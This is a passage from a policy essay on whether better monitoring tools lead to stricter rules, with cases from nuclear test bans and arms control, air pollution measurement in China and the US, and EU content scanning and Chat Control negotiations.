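Both sides then moved towards a deal, but for different reasons. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev afterwards offered two or three inspections a year. A declassified history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) describes this offer as a political concession. He seems to have believed that the Americans had already agreed. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts two informal conversations without an interpreter, after which the Soviet side thought the US negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

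According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year in February 1963. That number had some technical basis. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, expected 40 or 50 suspicious events a year in the Soviet Union, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File*, and thought that other US information might rule out as many as half. Seven inspections would then have covered roughly 30 per cent of the remainder, the same share that the United States had proposed in 1960. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko argues that the Americans' willingness to halve their earlier quota showed that the quota had never had any foundation.

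Resolving the dispute over four inspections a year probably would not have produced a complete ban. Khrushchev refused all inspections when the final talks opened in July 1963. Richards and Zavales also doubt that the US Senate would have approved a complete ban even if the two leaders had agreed on a number of inspections. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes, and the negotiators finished within two weeks. The Senate approved the treaty, which contains no verification provisions, by 80 votes to 19.

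The ability to detect tests affected what the US government was willing to propose. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban only tests that were "policeable", by which he meant those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. His offer comes close to an official statement that the available tools shaped the government's aim. Poor detection also made the treaty broader in one respect, because it covers peaceful nuclear explosions in the air, sea and space, which governments could not reliably tell from weapons tests.

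But the treaty's bans did not exactly match what could be detected. It banned tests in outer space even though a US government panel had warned in 1962 that they would be difficult to detect. The United States launched its first satellites designed to detect such tests a week after the treaty took effect.

Other motives would have produced much the same treaty. Fallout from tests in the air frightened the public, and underground tests produced very little of it. The US military wanted to keep improving its weapons, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that extensive underground testing continued. Both concerns were reasons to ban tests in the air and allow them underground, so the text of the treaty can't show how much detection mattered.

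### Better detection without a wider ban

The years after 1963 are more informative because detection tools improved quickly. If poor detection had been the main obstacle to a complete ban, support for one should have grown as seismology improved.

The ability to detect cheating decided what Foster's agency, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed to ban. By 1965 the agency estimated that three inspections a year, the last Soviet offer, would detect as much as seven, the last American demand, would have in 1963. Foster proposed a ban on tests above seismic magnitude 4.5 with no inspections, as well as a complete ban under which a country could demand an inspection before withdrawing. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, favoured the threshold ban and was ready to reduce US demands on inspection. Both men already wanted a treaty, partly to discourage countries such as India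 and Israel from building bombs, so better seismology mainly changed the terms they would accept.

The Joint Chiefs were not persuaded. They had refused to count on new detection methods until these were "in being and proven", and in 1965 they argued that tests too small to detect could still produce valuable results. They also opposed the threshold partly for a reason unrelated to detection, which was that the Soviet Union led in large weapons and could use small tests to catch up in the rest. The Soviet government had withdrawn its offer of inspections and maintained that none were necessary.

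According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States asked for in 1963. Governments still carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty, about one a week.

In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could by then identify explosions of magnitude 4.5, which is about one kiloton at Balapan and five in Nevada, so the limits of detection cannot explain such a high ceiling. To check compliance, however, the parties now also had to estimate how big an explosion was, and the correct formula for converting magnitude to kilotons depended on the local rock. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal 150-kiloton test at Balapan would have estimated about 470 kilotons.

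In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how, from 1982 to 1990, the two governments renegotiated the checks for this treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, neither of which they had ratified. The talks produced new procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance. Van Der Vink and Paine also conclude that people can misuse technical arguments for political ends.

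Negotiators produced a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after the Cold War had ended. Its monitoring system includes 170 seismic stations, the same number as in the plan from the 1958 conference. The 50 main stations can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, whereas US experts had expected the denser network planned in 1958 to detect events only down to about 4 to 4.5. Other instruments detect sound in the air and the ocean and sample the air for radioactive particles.

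The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Approval required 67. Opponents doubted that anyone could verify the treaty and that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them. The National Academies later reviewed both questions. Their 2002 report found that the completed monitoring network could identify explosions of 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. Their 2012 report found that monitoring had improved substantially since then, but neither report led to another vote.

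The ban is still not in force in 2026, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which President Putin presented as matching the American position. In a 2026 seminar at Princeton University, Paul Richards discussed the advances in monitoring since 1996 and what happens when policymakers are hostile to conclusions the technical community strongly holds.

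The test ban suggests that poor detection can prevent an activity from being banned, even though reliable detection is not enough to bring about a ban. The evidence that poor detection prevents bans is weaker than it looks, because some officials who complained about detection had other reasons to keep testing.

### Banning what nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a strong counterexample to the idea that governments ban only what they can check. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it provides for no routine inspections. Checking compliance would have been extremely difficult because the organisms are microscopic and a laboratory that makes vaccines uses much the same equipment as one that makes weapons.

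The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. Its officials thought a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for them, so they had less to fear from a rival who cheated. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheating and expose commercial secrets and research on defences against biological attack.

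Diplomats separated chemical from biological weapons in negotiations around 1970, partly because many of them thought a chemical ban would need checks on compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not signed until 1993. It requires countries to declare their stocks and relevant factories, has international inspectors check them, and lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of another. The chemical industry helped shape the inspections by pressing for limits that would protect its trade secrets.

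Chemical weapons were not obviously harder to monitor than biological ones. A likelier explanation for the difference is that armies took chemical weapons more seriously, so an undetected violation would have mattered more. If so, monitoring tools matter most when a government would lose a lot if another country cheated. Governments may accept a ban they can't check if they think the weapon is nearly useless, although Soviet leaders evidently did not think that about biological weapons.

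### When inspections help the other side

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rival countries seldom agree to limit their arms because the information that reassures one side can put the other in danger. An agreement should leave both better off, since rivals that both build up their arms often end up poorer with much the same balance of power. A country could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere, but what they learned could endanger it.

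In their model, one country might secretly build a weapon while another watches. Under a deal, the watching country makes concessions and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. The deal can hold without inspections if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where k is the cost of trying to build the weapon, λ is the chance of succeeding in one period, and G is how much better off success would leave the cheat than being caught. S is the total benefit of having a deal, τ is the chance that the watcher spots an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ is the weight both countries put on the next period. Success is visible at once. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

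Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to cheat costs 1, has a 10 per cent chance of success and would bring a gain of 60, while the deal is worth 10. Ignoring the discount for time, cheating brings an expected gain of 5. The watcher must then have at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If its spies and satellites give it only a 20 per cent chance, it needs inspections. But inspectors also see where the other country is weak. If inspections thorough enough to raise the chance to 35 per cent would reveal so much that the watcher would rather attack than keep the deal, no level of inspection works. A new satellite that gave the watcher a 50 per cent chance from outside the country would make a deal possible again.

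Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three historical periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the agency that hid weapons work and guarded his life. The United States was then supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and US officials took the obstruction as a sign that it had something to hide.

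Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy to spot in a shipyard. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft. Britain resisted inspections because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where civilian aviation ended and military aviation began. This is good evidence that monitoring tools shape regulatory intent, since the difficulty of checking kept a limit out of the US position before any rival could reject it.

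The third period is the Cold War. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count silos from space. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for medium-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

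Better monitoring can therefore make agreement harder. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, which applies the theory to new technologies, distinguishes between instruments that work from outside a country and those that need its consent. Better satellites help because they expose only what a rival could already see. More sensitive instruments used by inspectors may make agreement harder, unless the host can confirm that they collect only what the treaty allows. New technology can also make concealment easier, so governments need more intrusive checks to be equally confident.

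Coe and Vaynman do not work through the 1963 test ban, but it mostly fits their argument. The treaty banned tests that countries could largely monitor from outside, and Soviet leaders called inspections a cover for spying. The later history fits less well. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents are powerful mainly because the risks of inspection keep monitoring too weak to satisfy them. Yet the Joint Chiefs also disliked what a threshold would do to the balance of weapons, and better monitoring would not have changed that. The biological weapons ban fits only if governments thought there was little to gain from cheating, and the Soviet programme makes that hard to believe.

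### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Political scientists have since extended this argument to 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is widely used, a close inspection exposes many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

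| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Fewest obstacles: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Countries rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspections are necessary but tolerable: production of nuclear fuel | Agreements almost always fail: cyber weapons, drones |

A technology can become harder to monitor as it gains new uses. Early satellites had few uses, and US intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites. During the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial jobs, and spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also damage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. US officials said in 1984 that they could not verify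 a complete ban, and that inspections close enough to help with verification would reveal too much about American systems.

The same reasoning puts military AI in the bottom right of the table, though this is a forecast about future treaties. The biological weapons ban is the one exception among the technologies there, and it was badly flawed because it lacked verification. The classification involves judgement, since researchers who already know which talks failed must decide what counts as easy to tell apart.

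It also suggests another explanation for the missile agreement of 1972. An arms limit can become easier to check because the weapon has changed, even if the monitoring tools have not. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and military missiles with the same boosters from the same facilities, so a freeze would have needed inspections of both. By the end of the decade it was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. Satellites were also improving, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

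## Did better measurement of pollution lead to stricter rules?

The effects of monitoring air pollution can be studied statistically, unlike those of monitoring arms treaties, which are too few. Hundreds of cities received pollution monitors at different times, often for reasons that had little to do with how much their governments cared about clean air. Satellites also let economists estimate pollution in places and on days without ground measurements. The resulting studies are the best quantitative evidence on what a monitoring tool changes, but most of them measure air quality or the number of penalties, and either can change while the law stays the same.

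### An embassy's readings and China's national limit

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed a monitor for PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that lodge deep in the lungs, and began tweeting the readings every hour. China's 1996 air quality standard covered coarser particles but set no separate limit for PM2.5. Hasan and Myllyvirta recount in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* that the embassy's account drew enormous attention in November 2010 when it called the air "Crazy Bad", a label its developers had written as a joke for a level they never expected to see.

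On 29 February 2012 the Chinese government added PM2.5 to the national standard. *Addition of PM2.5 into the National Ambient Air Quality Standards of China* (You, 2014) credits the embassy and environmental groups with helping the public understand that the official index disagreed with what people could see because it left out fine particles. Caixin's *China Goes to War on PM2.5* (2012) reported that growing public demands had swayed the government.

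The environment ministry was already revising the standard and released a draft in November 2010, the same month as the "Crazy Bad" reading. In May 2011 the Regulatory Assistance Project (2011), an advisory group, wrote to a Chinese research academy to ask for a mandatory national PM2.5 limit, which the draft lacked. In September 2011 officials announced pilot projects to monitor PM2.5. Most of the public campaigning came after that announcement, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *State Monopoly of Environmental Quality Monitoring and Reporting* (2012), so the campaign can't explain the pilots, although three years of embassy readings might. I think China was going to revise its standard anyway, but the embassy's readings probably helped to get fine particles into it.

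China could have measured PM2.5 routinely long before it set a limit. Researchers had measured it in Wuhan for two weeks in 1988, and a 2003 study found that most of the particles collected in urban Beijing were fine ones. The US embassy added public readings that Chinese officials did not control. In June 2012, three months after the government adopted the limit, a vice-minister asked foreign embassies to stop publishing "unrepresentative air quality information". Draft regulations under review at the time would have barred anyone from publishing environmental readings without approval.

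The new standard set an annual PM2.5 limit of 35 micrograms per cubic metre for the places where people live, and 15 for nature reserves and similar areas, which was also the US limit at the time. The Regulatory Assistance Project had observed that China usually chose targets it could readily meet, whereas the United States and Europe based theirs on what health required and took as long as they needed to meet them. The PM2.5 limit departed from China's usual practice, perhaps because nobody knew how far the cities were from meeting it. China had no official nationwide data on PM2.5 when it chose the number, and the ministry ordered the first 74 cities to start monitoring only in May 2012, so in this respect the rule led to the monitoring. According to Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), just three of the 74 cities met the limit in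 2013, and the average level was 72 micrograms.

China has since tightened the limit. People's Daily's *China balances GDP growth with air quality* puts the new annual limit at 30 micrograms from March 2026 and 25 after 2030. The average for larger cities had already fallen to 28 by 2025. After more than a decade of good data, the government had chosen a limit for 2026 that the average larger city already met. Better measurement might lead a cautious government to set more realistic limits, but not much more ambitious ones.

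### Embassy monitors in other cities

The US State Department went on to install more than 50 monitors around the world. *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits* (Jha and La Nauze, 2022) used satellite estimates of pollution in 466 cities, 50 of which had an embassy monitor, to compare changes in pollution after an embassy began reporting with changes in cities without a monitor. The comparison cities were also outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (University of Queensland, *Real-time air quality data life-saving*, 2022).

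PM2.5 fell by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre in cities with monitors, relative to cities without them. The State Department also saved money, because it pays diplomats extra for hardships such as dirty air. At the median embassy, those payments fell by about $34,000 a year, while a monitor cost less than $10,000.

An embassy monitor gives the host government no new legal power, so the reason the air improved is unclear. The researchers suggested several explanations, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The readings may have given officials the evidence they needed to justify a policy, residents may have demanded action or changed their own behaviour, or local authorities may have felt implicit pressure from Washington. The published result is a fall in pollution rather than a count of new laws, so it can't show how often governments came to want stricter rules. The State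 Department chose which cities got monitors, and if it favoured places where concern about pollution was already growing, some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

In an experiment in China, Buntaine and colleagues compared private appeals to regulators about firms' violations with public complaints on social media. *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025) reports that the public complaints cut violations by 60 per cent and sulphur dioxide concentrations by 12 per cent. The researchers concluded that public complaints gave regulators a stronger reason to avoid unrest and a weaker one to protect economic growth. The complaints used hourly emissions data that China's environment ministry already received from major polluters, so local officials' priorities changed because of publicity rather than better measurement.

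In March 2025 the State Department stopped publishing the embassy readings, citing a lack of funds. According to Hasan and Myllyvirta, six countries lost all access to air quality monitoring as a result. Achanta and Aung (2025) also report, in *Air quality indicators*, that the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* withdrew its acceptance of their paper on Indian cities because the raw data were no longer public.

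The shutdown is a chance to test what happens when the readings stop. If they kept governments under pressure, pollution should now rise more, or planned rules should stall more, in those six countries than in places with their own monitors. Satellites can still measure the pollution.

### Automatic monitors and false reports

Chinese city leaders had good reasons to report clean air. In 2014 the environment ministry agreed three-year air quality targets with every province, and a mayor's chances of promotion depended partly on meeting environmental targets. Local governments reported the pollution data themselves.

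The central government then automated the monitoring stations. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after the switch, using 654 separate comparisons. Changing a station's equipment does not change the actual pollution, so a sudden jump in the reported figures suggests that the earlier ones were too low. Reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed at the higher level. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) adds that the estimate was positive in more than 70 per cent of the 123 cities, and clearly distinguishable from chance in 33 of them, which is too widespread a pattern for a few dishonest cities to have produced.

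In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng (2024) studied how local enforcement changed after the central government installed 552 automated pollution monitors in smaller cities in 2015. They collected more than 55,000 enforcement records and compared firms near a monitor with firms farther away in the same city, before and after it was installed. The 2020 version of the paper reports that the probability of enforcement rose by 60 per cent for firms within 10 kilometres of a monitor. Enforcement of water and solid waste rules did not change, so a general crackdown is an unlikely explanation.

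Regulators might only have shifted their attention to firms near monitors from firms elsewhere, so Axbard and Deng also compared whole cities. The central government allocated monitors by population and area, so two cities on either side of a cutoff could be nearly the same size but have different numbers of monitors. Each additional monitor increased enforcement by about 20 per cent and reduced satellite-measured pollution by about 3 per cent.

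The regulations already existed, and the central government had set its targets before the monitors arrived. The effect appeared only where mayors faced incentives from above, which Axbard and Deng tested using the ages at which a mayor's promotion prospects change sharply. They found little sign that residents became more aware of pollution. The monitors gave Beijing a way to make mayors do what it already wanted. This supports Steinhardt's claim that tools make existing political will more effective, but it provides much less evidence about whether tools create that will.

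At the local level, though, monitors do seem to have influenced what officials chose to regulate, because their readings served as a proxy for air quality across the city. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* reports that cities concentrated on the areas around automated monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2 per cent compared with areas farther away. A bulletin from HKUST (2025), a university in Hong Kong, describes 121 documents from 72 cities that set out measures specifically for areas near monitors, such as limits on coal use, traffic restrictions and dust suppression. Satellite data suggest that the probability of industrial activity within three kilometres of a monitor fell by about 10 per cent.

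Officials also found ways to influence the people who ran the monitors. After several local governments tried to manipulate the readings, the central government handed control of the stations to outside firms. Axbard and Deng found that the readings then agreed more closely with satellite data, and that monitors had larger effects on enforcement. But *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments began buying more from the firms assigned to monitor them. After these purchases, reported pollution fell, and so did enforcement against nearby polluters.

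### Sulphur dioxide by the ton

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations turns rain acidic, which damages lakes and forests. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, the US Congress capped total emissions from power plants and let the plants trade allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A plant that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that faced higher costs.

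A trading scheme of this kind needs a reliable count of tons, because a plant that under-reports by 1,000 tons in effect gains 1,000 allowances. If a rule instead requires every plant to fit a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from the exhaust, a regulator can check compliance by looking at the scrubber. For the trading scheme, Congress therefore required continuous monitors in the smokestacks. One instrument measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the gas and another measures how fast the gas is flowing, and multiplying the two gives the weight emitted each hour. If a monitor is down for long, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fills the gap with deliberately high estimates, so plants have a reason to keep it working.

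Stack monitors already existed, and the EPA had required them at some new plants since the 1970s. The wish to reduce acid rain came from damage to lakes and forests and from years of complaints by Canada and the north-eastern states, not from the monitors. But the monitors did make emissions trading much easier to trust. Trading could have worked on engineers' estimates, based on the amount of coal burned and its sulphur content, but buyers and sellers would have had more to argue about.

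A government's willingness to punish polluters can depend on the legal status of a monitor's readings as well as their accuracy. In the American programme, the monitor's figure determines how many allowances a plant owes. China's environment ministry has been warier of automatic data. Dialogue Earth's *People power monitoring pollution in China* cites a 2016 letter in which the ministry said that data collected on site took precedence as evidence over data from automatic monitors.

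The 1990 law also required power plants to monitor their carbon dioxide emissions, but it did not limit them. After decades of precise readings, the US government still has not settled whether it wants a limit. In 2026 the EPA rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which *Rebuilding GeoHealth* describes as the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles, power plants and other sources.

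### A limit set by the laboratory

Under US drinking water law, the legal limit for a contaminant depends partly on how well it can be measured. The EPA first sets a health goal, the level at which it expects no harm, without considering cost or technology. It then sets an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible. If measuring a contaminant in water isn't feasible, the agency can require a method of treatment instead of a limit. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's argument that regulators who can't measure a result have to require something else.

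In 2024, the EPA set its limits for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water at the lowest concentration that laboratories across the country could reliably measure. These two synthetic chemicals break down extremely slowly, and companies used them for decades in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. The EPA concluded that no level of exposure was known to be safe, but a laboratory can only certify that the amount of a chemical in water is too small to measure, not that there is none.

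Few cases in pollution law show a monitoring tool affecting strictness this directly. With less sensitive laboratories, the same health goal would have led to a looser limit. The EPA regulated the chemicals because of evidence of harm, not because instruments could detect them. A feasible limit also depends on what water treatment can remove and what it costs. The law requires the agency to review its limits at least every six years, so more sensitive tests could eventually support a stricter one. If the limit then changed without any new findings about health, that would be good evidence that tools influence how strict rules are.

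### Leaks that anyone can see

Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light. Satellites can measure it by detecting how much light at those wavelengths is missing from sunlight reflected off the ground. Some instruments scan whole regions at low resolution, while others have high enough resolution to trace a large plume to one site. Clouds block the view, and small leaks are easy to miss.

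The European Union's methane regulation drew on this progress in measurement, although concern about warming seems to have come first. The delay to its import rules had more to do with energy supplies than with measurement quality.

The United Nations Environment Programme runs a system that notifies governments and companies when satellites detect a large methane plume. In its early years, recipients left most of the notices unanswered. Some may have fixed the leak without replying, and some operators may have doubted the reading or not known whose equipment was responsible. But the notices were free, and more governments would presumably have replied if a lack of information had been the main thing holding them back.

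### Choosing not to look

American air quality law gives local officials a reason to prefer poor measurement. When monitors show that a county exceeds a national limit, its factories face stricter permits, more inspections and larger fines. If the problem continues, the federal government can withhold approval for highway projects. Yet *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?* (Grainger and Schreiber, 2019) notes that state and local regulators design their own monitoring networks. Local officials therefore help decide where to measure the pollution that could trigger these penalties.

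Grainger, Schreiber and Chang found in 2018 that some monitors were in the cleaner parts of their counties, for example upwind of major polluters. Resources for the Future's *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network* accepts that the network misses pollution hotspots but warns that statistics can't show why. An official might have chosen a site to avoid penalties, or because it had electricity and a locked gate. The satellite estimates used to compare locations are also uncertain. Undark's *States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest* (2022) quotes a description of them as "informed guesses".

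*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether pollution monitors tended to shut down on days when local governments had themselves issued a warning of bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, it found clusters with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Those areas are a minority of the country, but maintenance and random breakdowns do not easily explain the patterns, because neither should follow pollution forecasts. A power plant in the sulphur dioxide scheme would gain little from shutting down its monitor, because the EPA fills gaps in the data with high estimates.

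Measuring airborne particles has mostly meant collecting filters by hand and sending them to a laboratory, so the EPA allows many sites to do it only every sixth day and publishes the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Neither the weather nor the working week runs on a six-day cycle, so neither should have caused a difference.

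The air was 1.6 per cent cleaner on the monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap around sites that took measurements every day, and it disappeared when a site that measured every sixth day closed. The gap was more than 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero after a period of clean air. Local governments were 10 per cent more likely to issue public appeals to reduce pollution on monitored days, which suggests that some of them helped cause the gap.

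Daily measurement would remove the opportunity, but it costs more. Zou cites EPA figures of about $41,000 a year for a site that measures daily and $21,000 for one that measures every sixth day. Across some 600 sites, the less frequent schedule saved about $12 million a year, which is small compared with the costs of failing to meet the standard. The EPA tried to require more frequent measurement of PM2.5 in the 1990s, but then exempted states that complained about the expense. Continuous monitors, which avoid most of the manual work, became increasingly available from the mid-2000s, and in 2009 the EPA began accepting a growing number of them for judging compliance. Zou calculated that, at the rate states were adopting them, the PM2.5 network would not be fully continuous until 2035.

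## How did automated scanning and age checks change internet law?

Private companies built most of the tools for monitoring the internet, often years before any law required them. YouTube started checking uploads against copyrighted films and songs in 2007, and Microsoft released software for finding known images of child abuse in 2009. Lessig had broadly expected governments to use technology that businesses had built for their own reasons. Legislators could point to filters that already worked, although they often wanted more than those filters could do.

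### Matching known files and guessing about new ones

Content matching finds copies of files that someone has already put on a list. Software reduces each listed file to a *hash*, a string of numbers that works like a fingerprint, then hashes every new upload and compares the result with the list. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms use hashes designed to stay similar when someone crops or compresses a picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA turns an image black and white, divides it into a grid and records the shading in each square.

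Matching can't find a picture that nobody has put on the list. For new material, platforms need a *classifier*, a program that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely it is that a picture or conversation is illegal. The operator chooses a score above which the program raises an alarm. A lower cutoff catches more illegal material and also flags more innocent people. (Rules on marking AI-generated content deal with a separate problem, which is where a picture came from.)

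Even a small error rate causes trouble when nearly everything a scanner sees is innocent. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent messages on a service that carries one billion messages a day. It will raise about a million false alarms a day. The share of alarms that are correct is

tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of messages that are illegal, t is the share of illegal messages that the classifier catches, and f is the share of innocent messages that it wrongly flags. With invented numbers, and t set at 90 per cent, the result depends heavily on whose messages the service scans:

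| | Everyone | People already under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Messages scanned per day | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Illegal messages among them | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Illegal messages caught | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| False alarms | about 1,000,000 | 995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 82% |

The same software is far more reliable when it scans only suspects, but then it misses the 5,000 illegal messages sent by people nobody suspects. European lawmakers are still arguing over this trade-off.

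### Copyright filters and Article 17

YouTube introduced its matching system, now called Content ID, in the same year that the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over pirated clips. Copyright owners supply reference files. When an upload matches one, the owner can block the video, collect its advertising money or track how many people watch it.

In 2016 the European Commission proposed that platforms holding large amounts of uploaded work should take measures "such as the use of effective content recognition technologies". Its impact assessment described the fingerprinting products already on the market, including Content ID. Because officials cited existing tools when they explained the rule, this case is better evidence that such tools influence regulation than the methane law is.

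But the wish to regulate also came from record companies, which complained that YouTube paid them much less than subscription services did, because the law protected it from liability for what its users uploaded. They wanted a stronger position in licence negotiations. Content ID made a duty to keep out unlicensed songs look practical, but it didn't create their grievance.

The final directive of 2019 dropped the reference to recognition technology after large protests against "upload filters". Article 17 instead makes platforms liable unless they have made their "best efforts" to obtain a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified. Whether their efforts suffice depends partly on "the availability of suitable and effective means and their cost". Young companies with low turnover have lighter duties, but large platforms could hardly meet theirs without recognition technology.

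Poland challenged the article, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that platforms with huge numbers of uploads had to filter automatically, since nobody at the hearing could name an alternative. The court upheld the article but held that a filter which could not adequately tell lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. This limits how much automatic blocking governments may demand, because a matching system can recognise a song but can't judge whether a video uses it as parody.

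### Private messages in the European Union

Several large companies voluntarily used the scanning software PhotoDNA for years. In December 2020 an EU privacy law began to cover messaging services, which put the legality of scanning in doubt, and Facebook paused its scanning of messages in Europe. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption so that companies could keep scanning, which it would have had no reason to do if the software did not exist.

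In May 2022 the Commission went further and proposed *detection orders*, under which an authority could make a service search for known images, new images and grooming, meaning adults approaching children in order to abuse them. Mondaq's *Chat Control* lists the safeguards, which included time limits of 24 months for images and 12 for grooming. The Commission's impact assessment put PhotoDNA's rate of false alarms at no more than one in 50 billion. For grooming, it cited a Microsoft tool whose alarms were right 88 per cent of the time. The Commission wanted companies to search for all three, even though the tools differed greatly in accuracy.

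The proposal also covered messages with *end-to-end encryption*, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The company carrying them sees only scrambled data, so it cannot check the contents for matches. It could instead use *client-side scanning*, in which software on the user's phone checks a picture before encrypting it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Apple announced such a system in 2021 and quietly shelved it in 2022 after criticism. A group of security researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception, spread across everyone's devices.

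The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its negotiating position in November 2023. The member states, which negotiate through the Council, could not agree on a position. In October 2025 Denmark, then chairing the Council, proposed dropping compulsory detection. Mondaq attributes the proposal to persistent concerns about fundamental rights, cybersecurity and the reliability of the available technology. Better software might have resolved the concern about reliability, but it would not have satisfied people who objected to anyone searching their messages.

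On 20 March 2026 the Parliament rejected an extension of the temporary exemption by 307 votes to 306, and voluntary scanning lost its legal basis on 3 April. Members voted against the exemption again in July, by 311 to 228, yet the Council was able to adopt a new one later that month. PhotoDNA could do the same job throughout, but a one-vote margin in March had decided whether companies could lawfully use it.

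By late November the negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). At least nine governments wanted companies to be allowed to search unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. Some wanted to allow searches for known images only. The Parliament wanted to limit searches to known material and specific users, and to require approval in advance.

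Negotiators distinguished between known and new material, much as the tools do, with matching used for known material and classifiers for new. This suggests that the tools affected how negotiators framed their positions. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that more than 600 researchers argued in a letter of 1 December that no reliable system for detecting new material or grooming could get its error rate "below a few percent". At 2 per cent, the hypothetical service above would raise 20 million false alarms a day. The researchers also argued that matching programs like PhotoDNA are less precise than their makers claim and easy to evade. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, disagrees and considers matching effective and protective of privacy.

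Governments feared that the Parliament's approach of searching only individual suspects would reduce the amount of abuse material found, as *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* reports from a September negotiating session. In a paper of 27 November, the Irish presidency of the Council proposed making the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent and adding compulsory orders limited to particular users or parts of a service. Critics responded that this would add the orders to voluntary scanning instead of replacing one with the other, according to HeadTopics' *Chat scanning*. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

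### Britain's power to require accredited technology

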